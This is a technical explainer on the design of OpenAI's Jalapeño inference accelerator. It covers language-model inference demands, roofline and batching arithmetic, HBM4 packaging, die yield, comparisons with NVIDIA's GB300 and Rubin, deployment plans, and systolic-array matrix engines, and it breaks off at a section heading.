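# The hardware design of OpenAI's Jalapeño inference processor

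## What running a language model demands of a chip

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, an accelerator it designed with Broadcom to run large language models, not train them. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 24 June and described it as designed from scratch for that job, rather than as a general-purpose accelerator adapted from earlier kinds of AI work.

Jalapeño is built for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Most inference happens on GPUs, graphics processors that have become general machines for doing many calculations in parallel. Jalapeño is an ASIC, an application-specific integrated circuit, which gives up some of that generality to do a narrower task well. In January, Ma and Patterson (2026), who work at Google, wrote in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that nobody had yet designed a GPU, or a TPU (Google's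 own accelerator), solely for language-model inference. Manufacturers had instead scaled down their training systems. Ma and Patterson think this is a poor fit because only one half of inference resembles training.

### One request, two phases

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores what it learned in training as billions of fixed numbers called weights. Suppose a user pastes in a report 8,000 tokens long and asks for a summary. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. All 8,000 tokens go through each layer together, so the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

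The model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Each token requires a complete pass through the layers, which cannot begin until the model has the previous token.

Each pass also needs the earlier text for attention, the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it. Attention uses a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. These vectors do not change once the chip has computed them, so it stores them in the KV cache and rereads them for each new token. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* explains that without the cache, the chip would reprocess the entire text at every step, and the total work in attention would grow with the cube of the text's length instead of the square.

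This saving requires extra memory. The same guide gives the example of Llama 2-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 26 GB. The KV cache for a single conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up another 6.7 GB, so the caches for four such conversations take up more memory than the weights. Newer designs, in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values, need a much smaller cache.

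Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes a model that has 30 billion weights but uses only 3.3 billion for each token, with 8 experts chosen out of 128. A decode step for one user therefore reads 6.6 GB of weights at 16 bits, but the machine must keep all 60 GB in memory because the next token may need different experts.

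These bytes come from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor in the same package. Ma and Patterson put the bandwidth of one stack of HBM4, the newest generation, at about 2 terabytes per second, sixteen times that of a stack from 2013. Between 2012 and 2022, the peak 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

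### The roofline rule

Whether arithmetic or memory sets the pace comes down to a ratio. The arithmetic intensity of a computation, as *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) defines it, is the number of operations it performs divided by the number of bytes it loads from memory. A chip has a ratio of its own, peak operations per second over bytes per second. A processor with a peak of 1 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 50 GB/s, for instance, has a ratio of 20. The roofline rule then gives the best speed that a computation can reach:

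**attainable speed = the smaller of peak compute and (intensity × bandwidth)**

On a graph, this is a slope that rises to a flat ceiling, hence the name. A computation on the slope is memory-bound, meaning faster arithmetic units would not speed it up. A computation under the flat part is compute-bound.

A weight stored in 4 bits takes up half a byte. For each token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition with that weight, so the intensity is 4 operations per byte. Servers usually decode many requests together as a batch and fetch each weight once per step for all of them, which *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) likens to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. With B tokens in the batch, the chip does 2B operations for the same half byte, and the intensity rises to 4B.

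Large accelerators need a high intensity to keep their arithmetic units busy. Jalapeño needs about 870 operations per byte, based on the peak figures in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report of OpenAI's conference talk. A batch of 1, with an intensity of 4, can therefore use less than half a percent of the arithmetic units, and a batch of 64 can use 29%. The compute and memory limits meet at a batch of about 220 tokens, so on paper a batch of several hundred keeps the units fully occupied. Prefill follows the same formula with prompt length in place of batch size, so the 8,000-token report reaches an intensity of 32,000 and is compute-bound by a wide margin.

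The threshold depends on the number format. How To Scale Your Model puts it at 240 tokens for 16-bit weights on the TPU v5e, an older Google chip. Storing the weights in 8 bits while still calculating in 16 halves the traffic and lowers the threshold to 120. Calculating in 8 bits as well raises it back to 240, because the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit.

In practice decode falls well short of 4B, partly because a mixture-of-experts model spreads the batch over its experts. If the model chooses 8 of 128 experts for each token, each expert processes on average one token in sixteen. Filling the arithmetic units in those layers therefore takes a batch sixteen times as large, or about 3,500 tokens by the estimate above.

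The other reason is that each conversation has its own KV cache, so a larger batch increases operations and bytes in the same proportion. *How To Scale Your Model* derives an intensity of about 1 for ordinary 16-bit attention during decode, whatever the batch size. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives figures for the whole decode step in a real workload, run with a batch of 64 on an NVIDIA H20. The workload performed about 11 operations per byte, compared with the chip's ratio of 74. Even at 80% of the available bandwidth, it used only 12% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

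Prefill is usually compute-bound and decode memory-bound, but there are exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate hardware for prefill and decode, found that very short prompts reuse too little data to be compute-bound, and that decode moves towards the compute limit as batches grow large. At a batch size of 256, its decode chip, which had less arithmetic capacity, performed worse than the GPU it was meant to beat.

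### Many users or fast answers

Batching makes tokens cheap. It also makes each user wait, since every extra conversation adds its KV cache to the bytes that the chip must read before anyone gets the next token. While decode is memory-bound, the shortest possible step is

**step time = (batch size × KV cache per user + weights) ÷ memory bandwidth**

How To Scale Your Model applies this to eight TPU v5e chips serving a 13-billion-weight model with contexts of 8,192 tokens and a KV cache one-fifth the size of Llama 2's.

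| Users in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 ms | 240 | 240 |
| 8 | 5.6 ms | 179 | 1,429 |
| 32 | 10.5 ms | 95 | 3,048 |
| 64 | 17.0 ms | 59 | 3,757 |

Adding users raises total output by less as their number grows. Eight users together get six times the output of one, and each loses a quarter of the speed. Doubling from 32 users to 64, at the bottom of the table, adds less than a quarter to the total and slows each user by more than a third, because the caches are now larger than the weights. With Llama 2's full-sized cache, the memory is full at 16 users, and the total never exceeds 788 tokens per second.

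Measured systems show the same curve. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs the InferenceX benchmark of inference hardware, describes a GPU configuration in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Operators who want agents to finish long chains of steps quickly face this tradeoff, which in this configuration was a roughly thirtyfold drop in output for a tenfold gain in speed.

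### Delays that do not shrink

The formula for step time gives a lower bound, and at small batches real machines take much longer. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a modelling study from NVIDIA Research, adds the missing term. A step takes the longer of its compute time and its memory time, plus any delay that doesn't overlap with either. That delay hardly depends on how many users share the step, so the same few hundred microseconds are a small part of a long step for a large batch but may be most of a short step for one user.

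Some of the delay comes from starting programs. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, each of which carries out one operation, such as attention. In *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) measured 2.1 microseconds to launch an empty kernel on an NVIDIA H100, or 1.3 with CUDA graphs, a feature that records the series once and replays it. The H100 can read the 2.48 GB of weights of a small Llama model about 1,350 times a second, or once every 0.74 milliseconds, but each pass through the model needs 112 kernels. If each kernel stalls for 5 microseconds while it launches, waits for the previous kernel's slowest cores to finish and waits for its first data, the stalls add 0.56 milliseconds per pass, and the rate drops to about 770 passes a second.

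The 5-microsecond figure was a deliberately generous assumption. *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (Qiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports direct measurements of the gaps. With CUDA graphs, the whole H100 sat idle for about 1 microsecond at each of 80 kernel boundaries, which took up 50 to 100 microseconds per token in a step of a little over a millisecond. That total excludes the time spent waiting for weights to arrive after each kernel started.

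Chips with faster memory fall further short, in percentage terms, of the speed that their memory allows. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran models of 7 to 8 billion weights for a single user on four GPUs. On the main test, the slowest GPU, an L4 with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, reached 81% of the speed that its memory allowed. The H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, reached 27%. Chen then switched on CUDA graphs, which remove most of the launch overhead and change nothing else. The H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%. Launch overhead therefore explained part of the gap, but not all of it, since the H100 still ran at only a third of its limit.

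Cores also have to wait for one another. One way to reduce launch overhead is to fuse the whole model into a single kernel, called a megakernel. Cohere's megakernel raised North Mini Code from 185 to 292 tokens per second on an H100 whose bandwidth would allow about 470. But the cores in a megakernel must signal each other through memory when a result is ready. Qiang and colleagues found that one signal took 2.8 microseconds with moderate background traffic across the chip and 17.2 with heavy traffic. After they made the signalling safe in the megakernel they studied, a version with separate kernels that began loading their data early ran 5.7% faster than the megakernel.

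A chip must also exchange data quickly with other chips, because the largest models do not fit on one. Chips that share a layer must combine their partial results several times before the next layer can start. The messages are small when the batch is small, so the time each takes to arrive matters more than how many bytes per second the link can carry, or as Ma and Patterson put it, "latency trumps bandwidth". Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer at 1.5 microseconds each when more than 16 chips take part. For Llama3-70B, which has 80 layers, that adds up to 360 microseconds of waiting per token. On 128 chips, their model predicts at most 2,059 tokens per second for one user, or 486 microseconds per token, of which synchronisation takes roughly three-quarters.

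Adding users therefore slows each one very little at this end of the curve. In the same model, adding enough users to raise output per watt nearly thirtyfold lowers the speed for each from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second. It also follows that extra bandwidth soon brings little extra speed. SemiAnalysis calculates that eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs have enough bandwidth to give one user of GLM-5 3,047 tokens per second with 4-bit weights, or about half that with 8-bit weights. The best measured result, with 8-bit weights and software written specially for single users, was about 500 tokens per second.

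### Tokens per joule

According to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, the SemiAnalysis account of the chip (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), electricity at its datacentres currently limits OpenAI more than budget or floor space does, so the company cannot judge chips by price alone. An operator can order more accelerators far sooner than it can get a larger grid connection and the cooling and backup supply to match, so some operators build gas turbines on site.

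With a fixed power supply, a site's output depends on how many tokens it produces per joule. This equals tokens per second per watt, since a watt is a joule per second. A 100-megawatt site whose machines produce 5 tokens per joule generates 500 million tokens a second, and machines that produce 10 would double this without a new power line. Speed per chip can be misleading, because a site filled with chips that have twice the output of a rival but draw three times the power would produce a third fewer tokens on the same supply. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published on 25 August, therefore treats performance per unit of power as a better measure than performance per chip.

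Batching saves energy as well as time because each read of the weights serves the whole batch. Ma and Patterson roughly estimate that an HBM4 stack delivering 1,638 GB/s draws 40 watts, which works out to about 24 trillionths of a joule per byte. At that rate, reading the 26 GB of Llama 2-13B's weights once takes about 0.6 joules in the memory alone, whether the step produces one token or sixty-four.

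Judging chips only by tokens per joule would therefore favour very large batches and very slow answers. At Hot Chips, OpenAI paired this measure with the time to the last token, which is how long a user waits for the complete answer. It compared machines along the whole curve of waiting time against energy per token.

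## What OpenAI and Broadcom announced, and what is in the package

The 24 June announcement described Jalapeño's aims at length but gave almost no detail about its hardware. OpenAI said the architecture reduces data movement and balances compute, memory and networking, so that the chip works much closer to its theoretical peak. It added that early tests pointed to performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art".

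These claims relate to problems in decode, where arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data. OpenAI also wanted to combine the throughput of today's leading accelerators with latency close to that of the fastest specialised inference systems, although batching normally increases latency as well as throughput.

OpenAI gave almost no figures to support any of this. It did not state the chip's peak speed, memory capacity, bandwidth, power rating or size, or name the hardware it had compared the chip with. Engineering samples were running in the lab at their target frequency and power, but OpenAI disclosed neither target. The only precise figure it gave about the project was the nine months from initial design to tape-out.

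Anton Shilov was sceptical for this reason in Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. He also pointed out that beating the accelerators on sale in June, NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's MI350 series, would not show how Jalapeño compared with their successors, Rubin and the MI400 series. OpenAI said it was still measuring final performance and promised a technical report in the coming months. The specifications and benchmarks followed on 25 August. On 18 November, OpenAI published more about the circuit design of the compute blocks.

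### Who did what

OpenAI designed the chip's architecture, which covers its compute units, how they access memory and how they exchange results. It based the design on its plans for future models and on the kernels and serving software it already runs. Richard Ho leads the hardware programme.

Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and the networking. An architecture written as RTL describes only logic. In a project of this kind, the implementation partner turns that logic into a layout of transistors and wires, checks that every signal arrives within its clock cycle, and supplies proven circuits for standard jobs such as driving a serial link. Broadcom already does similar work on Google's TPUs, and Tom's Hardware suggests that reusing logic across its custom chips helped keep the schedule short. For the networking, Broadcom makes the Tomahawk switches that connect the chips.

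Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the finished chip is Broadcom's work. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reported that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas. But in the announcement, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of "co-developing our industry-leading silicon directly with OpenAI", and TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, calls Jalapeño a joint development.

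Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards, the racks and the assembly of the whole system. The announcement did not say who manufactures the chip. In August Shan and colleagues identified the manufacturer as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes NVIDIA's GPUs. TechInsights likewise reports that the chip is made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

The memory comes from a separate supplier. Tan told investors in September that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers (Millward, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, 2026). Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (2026), citing a Korean newspaper, reported in March that Samsung planned to supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4 for OpenAI's first processor in the second half of the year. Shan and colleagues also consider Samsung the likely supplier.

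Under this arrangement, OpenAI pays Broadcom's profit margin instead of NVIDIA's. Shan and colleagues describe Broadcom's margin as lower but still high, and count the difference as part of Jalapeño's cost advantage.

### What the photographs showed

The companies published pictures of a wafer and a finished package, which Tom's Hardware used to estimate the size of the chip. The package contains one large compute die surrounded by six stacks of HBM. HBM stacks have a known footprint, so Tom's Hardware used them for scale, taking each to be 10.975 mm on a side. It estimated that the compute die measures 25.46 × 33 mm, or about 840 mm².

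That is 98% of the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print as one die (858 mm²). The machine's field measures 26 × 33 mm, so by this estimate the die is as tall as the field and about half a millimetre narrower. Tom's Hardware warned that the pictures were poor and the result approximate.

A smaller chip sits beside the compute die. Tom's Hardware took it to be an I/O chiplet, which handles communication with the rest of the system, and identified the two blank pieces of silicon next to it as dummy dies. Dummy dies have no working circuits and fill gaps in the package so that it stays flat and its parts expand evenly as they heat up.

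The August disclosures agree with most of this. Shan and colleagues describe a single compute die as large as the reticle allows, made on TSMC's N3P process, and an I/O chiplet made on N3E, an earlier version of the same 3-nanometre generation. ServeTheHome reported that OpenAI's slides list 216 GiB of memory, which is consistent with six stacks of 36 GiB. That stack size also fits the 12-layer stacks Reuters had reported, since twelve 3 GiB dies make 36 GiB. The photographs are still the only source for the compute die's exact dimensions.

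The I/O chiplet contains the circuits for a PCIe connection to the host computer and for 32 high-speed serial lanes, which together carry 800 GB/s in each direction between the package and other accelerators. Moving these circuits off the compute die frees scarce area for arithmetic. It adds little delay, because the extra hop inside the package is short compared with the rest of the path to another chip.

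### Six stacks of HBM4

HBM is fast mainly because it is wide. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, each of which carries one bit at a time. Jalapeño's total memory bandwidth is 15.4 TB/s, or 123.2 trillion bits per second, and its six stacks have 12,288 pins between them. The speed of each pin is therefore

**15.4 TB/s × 8 bits ÷ (6 × 2,048 pins) ≈ 10 Gb/s**

Shan and colleagues give the same figure and compare it with 9.6 Gb/s for the HBM4 in NVIDIA's Rubin. Each of Jalapeño's stacks delivers about 2.6 TB/s. Ma and Patterson gave 2 TB/s for a typical HBM4 stack, which corresponds to 8 Gb/s per pin, so OpenAI is running each pin about a quarter faster.

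An ordinary circuit board cannot carry so many wires, so Jalapeño uses CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting dies side by side on a base with very fine wiring. The wires must also be short, because the HBM standard limits the distance between the memory and the chip it serves to about 6 mm, according to a PC Gamer article about an OpenAI patent. The memory stacks therefore have to sit right against the edge of the processor, and the length of that edge limits how many can fit.

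Three stacks in a row measure 32.9 mm by Tom's Hardware's figures, almost exactly the length of the compute die's long side. Six stacks would fill both long sides and leave the short ones for I/O. A seventh or eighth stack would require either more die edge, which in practice means a second die, or a way around the 6 mm limit. OpenAI's patent, published on 2 April 2026, covers one such way, in which small logic bridges embedded in the package relay signals to memory that is farther away. Six stacks placed directly against the die would not need these bridges, so the patent is better evidence that OpenAI has considered them than that Jalapeño uses them.

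### One large die

OpenAI and Broadcom put all of Jalapeño's compute on one die, whereas NVIDIA and AMD build their largest accelerators from several compute dies in one package. Tom's Hardware suggested that OpenAI and Broadcom may have wanted to cut latency as far as possible.

Two cores on the same die can exchange data over on-chip wires. If they are on different dies, the signal has to go through a transmitter at the edge of the first die, across the package and through a receiver on the second, which takes extra time and energy. Each crossing takes little time, but cores exchange partial results many times for each token, so the delays add up.

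The drawback of a large die is that more of them fail. Tiny flaws appear at random places on every wafer, and one in the wrong place can ruin a circuit. If the flaws are independent, the share of dies that have none is

**yield ≈ exp(−area × defect density)**

At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 840 mm² (8.4 cm²) would have 0.84 defects on average, and the chance of it having none would be exp(−0.84), or 43%. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 61 such dies, so about 26 would be flawless. If the same circuits were split between two dies of 420 mm², 66% of these smaller dies would be flawless. The factory can test them separately and pair only good ones, which would give about 40 complete chips from the wafer.

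A chip with many identical cores can recover most of this loss. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño has "yield harvesting" for both cores and channels, which means that the factory tests each die and permanently switches off any faulty unit. If the design includes more cores than the specification requires, a die with one bad core can still serve as a full chip.

Suppose that cores occupy 80% of the die, shared circuits occupy the other 20%, and any defect in the shared circuits makes the die unusable. At the same defect density, the shared circuits are free of defects on 85% of dies. With one spare core, the die can tolerate one defect in the cores, and the probability of having at most one is exp(−0.67) × (1 + 0.67), which is also about 85%. Multiplying the two gives a yield of 72%, or 44 usable dies per wafer instead of 26. A second spare core raises the yield to 82%, or 50 dies.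 Most of the remaining failures then come from the shared circuits, which spare cores cannot replace.

Neither the number of spare cores nor the defect density of TSMC's process is public, so Jalapeño's real yield may be quite different. Spare cores also take up area that goes unused on a defect-free die, and a die already at 98% of the reticle limit has little area left over.

Harvesting memory channels works in a similar way. HBM4 divides each stack into 32 channels, so Jalapeño's six stacks have 192, each supplying about 80 GB/s. If a defect damages the circuits that connect the die to one channel, switching that channel off loses about half a percent of the bandwidth and a little over 1 GiB of capacity. The specified 216 GiB is exactly the capacity of six full stacks, so there appears to be no spare, and such a chip would fall slightly short of the specification. A company that sells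 chips would probably have to market these as a lesser model, but OpenAI uses its own and can decide whether its software can work with them.

### Jalapeño beside GB300 and Rubin

OpenAI used NVIDIA's GB300 for most of its comparisons in August, and Rubin is the generation after it. Both have two compute dies in each package, whereas Jalapeño has one. Shan and colleagues compare Jalapeño with a single Rubin die, while OpenAI's power figures are for whole packages, so it is easy to end up comparing half of one product with the whole of another. The table gives figures per die and per package. Compute is the peak rate for 4-bit numbers without skipping zeros, in PFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second).

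| | Jalapeño | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | N3P | 4NP | N3P |
| Compute dies per package | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Per package** | | | |
| Peak 4-bit compute | 13.4 PFLOP/s | 15 PFLOP/s | 35 PFLOP/s |
| HBM | 216 GiB HBM4 | 288 GB HBM3E | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | about 19.7 TB/s |
| TDP | 700 W | 1,400 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| **Per compute die** | | | |
| Peak 4-bit compute | 13.4 PFLOP/s | 7.5 PFLOP/s | 17.5 PFLOP/s |
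| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | about 9.8 TB/s |
| Share of TDP | 700 W | 700 W | 900–1,150 W |

Jalapeño's figures come from OpenAI's Hot Chips slides, except for its process, which comes from Shan and colleagues. They also give Rubin's compute, power and pin speed, and Rubin's bandwidth is calculated from that pin speed and eight stacks. NVIDIA gives the memory sizes for both of its chips and the GB300's process, compute and bandwidth. The GB300's power rating comes from OpenAI. The capacities are comparable despite the different units, because NVIDIA's 288 GB consists of eight stacks of the same nominal size as Jalapeño's.

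A Rubin package has 2.6 times Jalapeño's peak arithmetic speed but draws 2.6 to 3.3 times the power. Per watt, Jalapeño's peak speed is almost the same as that of the 1,800 W version of Rubin and about a quarter higher than that of the 2,300 W version.

The chips differ most in memory. Jalapeño has six memory stacks for its one compute die, while Rubin has eight for two. Jalapeño can read 22 GB/s per watt of TDP, about twice as much as the 1,800 W Rubin and nearly four times as much as the GB300. Part of its lead over the GB300 comes from a newer process and memory generation. Rubin also has both, so Shan and colleagues consider it the fairer comparison.

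Jalapeño also has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic capacity. It can do about 870 operations per byte of memory traffic, compared with about 1,780 for Rubin and 1,875 for the GB300. With 4-bit weights, Rubin and the GB300 therefore need a batch of 440 to 470 tokens to reach the compute limit, about twice as many as Jalapeño. At modest batch sizes, decode leaves less of Jalapeño's arithmetic capacity idle. The extra bandwidth helps less in prefill, where arithmetic is the limit.

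A chip's TDP is the amount of power its power supply and cooling must be able to handle, and the chip may use less. OpenAI measured sustained power of 550 watts or less on the workloads it tested, at most 79% of the rating. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement to Axios in June that the samples had better thermal performance than expected.

### Samples, revisions and deployment

The chips that OpenAI tested in August were the A0 stepping, the first silicon back from the factory. Shan and colleagues reported that a revision, B0, was still being manufactured and was expected to deliver roughly 25% more performance per watt, which would reduce the energy needed for the same work by about 20%. They also attribute the 13.4 PFLOP/s in the table to B0, so the peak speed of the A0 chips that ran the benchmarks may have been different.

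OpenAI and Broadcom have consistently said they would first deploy the chip at the end of 2026. In June, Tan said large datacentres with Microsoft and other partners would begin using it in 2026, and OpenAI told Axios the real volume would come in 2027. In August, OpenAI wrote that it would first deploy the chip in its own computing infrastructure by the end of the year, and that it was still qualifying the chip for production and preparing its software. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reported that only a limited number of systems would be in place by then.

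Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output towards the end of that year. They say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. The company is working with neoclouds, which rent out AI computing, and plans to collect reliability data with datacentre partners through January.

Broadcom described a faster expansion on its 2 September earnings call. Tan said the company had shipped Jalapeño to OpenAI during the quarter, planned to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and could foresee more than 5 gigawatts in 2028 (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*). A week before the call, Shan and colleagues still described OpenAI's chips as engineering samples, so the first shipments were probably small.

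A full system of 128 Jalapeños, with its host computers and switches, needs about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 100-megawatt goal would take roughly 80,000 chips. The plan for 2027 would take just over a million, or somewhat fewer if its power figure includes cooling. Samsung's reported 800 million gigabits of memory would be enough for about 460,000 chips.

Datacentres may also not be ready when the chips arrive. Tan told investors that Broadcom could ship significantly more AI chips than it was forecasting, but that he was unsure whether customers could deploy them on time. Millward reports that Tan cited memory shortages and delays in building datacentres. Tan was speaking about Broadcom's customers in general, but OpenAI also depends on memory supply and datacentre construction. Axios reported in June that OpenAI's longer-term target is to have custom chips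 running 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029.

For now, OpenAI intends to keep Jalapeño for itself. The claim in June that the chip suited models from across the industry led Tom's Hardware to suggest that OpenAI might sell it to others. The claim also left it unclear whether Microsoft's datacentres would use the chip only for OpenAI's work. In August, Ho told Axios that OpenAI had no plans to offer the chip to anyone else because its own need was so great. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reported in late September that OpenAI had left open a broader rollout but expected to be fully occupied for a long time.

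OpenAI says it will continue to deploy chips from NVIDIA and others widely, for both inference and training, rather than replace them with Jalapeño. In June it told Axios that it was considering its own chips for training too.

OpenAI said in August that the second generation was deep in development and the third was taking shape. At Hot Chips, it said the second is meant to improve performance per watt and the third to make low-latency serving economical. Broadcom is already working on the third, according to Ehsan.

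Samsung may have a larger part in these later chips. TechSpot quotes Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI Korea, describing "joint production and research" with Samsung on next-generation chips. Kim did not explain what Samsung would do, and Samsung would not confirm anything about its customers. Samsung makes processors as well as memory, so it could manufacture a successor to Jalapeño, package it or only supply its HBM. According to a Korean report cited by TrendForce, a market research firm, it is too early to conclude that Samsung has won orders to make the chips.

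## The compute cores and their number formats

According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Jalapeño's compute die has 64 core slices, each with its own portion of the HBM. The chip peaks at 13.4 PFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, or about 209 trillion operations per second per slice. OpenAI has not said how many cores make up a slice.

A core's matrix engine does nearly all of this arithmetic, multiplying weights by activations, the numbers that represent the tokens as they pass through the model. Shan and colleagues report that the core also has vector units and a 64-bit scalar unit. The vector units apply one instruction to many 32-bit numbers at once, either floating-point (FP32) or whole (INT32). A language model needs them for steps such as softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions that add up to 1. The scalar unit works on one number at a time and handles loop counters,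 branches and memory addresses, which need more than 32 bits because a 32-bit address could reach only 4 GiB of the package's 216 GiB.

These units can also run programs that have little to do with language models. OpenAI's engineers showed Shan and colleagues the chip running the video game Doom at 36 frames per second and a fluid simulation in FP32.

### A grid that holds the weights still

Shan and colleagues describe the matrix engine as a weight-stationary systolic array, similar to the one in Google's TPU. TechInsights infers the same design from OpenAI's patents. The account by Shan and colleagues is stronger evidence because they visited OpenAI's labs, while a patent shows only that a company has considered a design. ServeTheHome's report on the Hot Chips slides mentions only a "tensor" engine.

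A systolic array is a grid of small cells that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. In the weight-stationary version, every cell holds one weight. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right on each clock cycle. The running totals move down, and finished results leave at the bottom. The Stanford course CS149 (2025) demonstrates the process with a 4×4 matrix, but a 2×2 matrix is enough.

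Suppose the cells in the top row hold the weights 2 and 1, and the cells in the bottom row hold 3 and 4. Token A has the values 5 and 1, and token B has the values 2 and 6. Each token's first value enters the top row, and its second value enters the bottom row one cycle later.

| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
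| 1 | A: 5×2 = 10 | | | |
| 2 | B: 2×2 = 4 | A: 5×1 = 5 | A: 10 + 1×3 = **13** | |
| 3 | | B: 2×1 = 2 | B: 4 + 6×3 = **22** | A: 5 + 1×4 = **9** |
| 4 | | | | B: 2 + 6×4 = **26** |

The result is (13, 9) for token A and (22, 26) for token B. The array loaded each weight once and used it for both tokens, and it never wrote a partial sum to memory. Each multiplier or adder also reads its input from a single register, which takes much less energy than selecting one value from a large register file, according to course notes from Louisiana State University.

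The cells were busy only half the time in this example, because the corners of the grid start late or finish early. For a square array, the total time is

**cycles = number of tokens + 2 × array width − 2**

The idle corners hardly matter with thousands of tokens, but the staggered timing also requires buffers to keep inputs and outputs in step. Abdelmaksoud, Agwa and Prodromakis (2024) note that these buffers reduce throughput and energy efficiency. They propose feeding the inputs in diagonally and rearranging the weights to match. OpenAI has not said how Jalapeño handles the timing.

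Real weight matrices are much larger than any array, so software cuts them into tiles. The array processes one tile after another, and accumulators below it add up the partial sums.

### Why smaller arrays help

The arrays in Google's TPUs were 128 cells wide up to the v5 generation and have been 256 wide since the v6e, according to SemiAnalysis' *Systolic array*. If a matrix does not divide evenly into tiles of that width, zeros fill the remaining space and the cells waste work multiplying them. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño supports smaller shapes than the TPU, but the size of its arrays is not public, so the widths in the following examples are illustrative.

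GPT-OSS 120B, one of the models OpenAI ran on Jalapeño, has layers 2,880 numbers wide. The table shows how much of the array's work is useful for a 2,880 × 2,880 matrix and for the 2,880 × 360 matrix each chip would get if eight chips shared the layer.

| Array width | 2,880 padded to | Useful work, 2,880 × 2,880 | 360 padded to | Useful work, 2,880 × 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3,072 | 88% | 512 | 66% |
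| 128 | 2,944 | 96% | 384 | 92% |
| 64 | 2,880 | 100% | 384 | 94% |

Padding wastes little compute on the full matrix but much more after tensor parallelism has cut the matrix into narrow pieces, at least on the widest array. Attention has the same problem even on one chip, because the vectors for each attention head are short. For example, according to SemiAnalysis, a head dimension of 128 limits the 256-wide array in Google's Ironwood TPU to 50% of its capacity.

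Wide arrays also use their cells poorly when the batch is small. An array typically loads weights one row per cycle, so a 128-wide array needs 128 cycles to load a tile. A batch of 8 tokens then uses those weights for only 8 cycles. Even if the array loads the next tile while it works on the current one, its cells are busy for 8 of every 128 cycles, or 6% of the time. A 32-wide array needs 32 cycles to load a tile, so its cells are busy 25% of the time. Sixteen of these arrays have as many cells as one 128-wide array and would finish the same work in a quarter of the time.

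In practice the gain during decode would be smaller, because the weights must arrive from HBM. With 4-bit weights, Jalapeño takes as long to read the weights from HBM as to do the arithmetic when the batch is about 220 tokens. An array takes as long to load a tile of weights as to process as many tokens as it has rows, so any array narrower than about 220, such as a 128-wide one, can load weights faster than HBM supplies them.

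Narrow arrays would still return results sooner. By the formula for the 2×2 example, 8 tokens take 262 cycles to pass through a 128-wide array and 70 through a 32-wide one, a difference of 0.11 microseconds at 1.70 GHz. A model performs several hundred multiplications in sequence for each token, so the saving could reach tens of microseconds, minus the extra time needed to add partial sums from more tiles.

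Small arrays, however, need more data from local memory. The sixteen 32-wide arrays have 512 input rows in total, compared with 128 for the single large one. Podcast Digest's *Chip design from the bottom up*, a summary of an interview with Reiner Pope of the chip company MatX, describes the same tradeoff between TPUs and GPUs. A TPU has a few large matrix units, so it has less register-file overhead per operation. A GPU has about a hundred nearly identical processors with small units, which suit varied work better. Jalapeño seems to fall between the two.

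### Four bits and a shared scale

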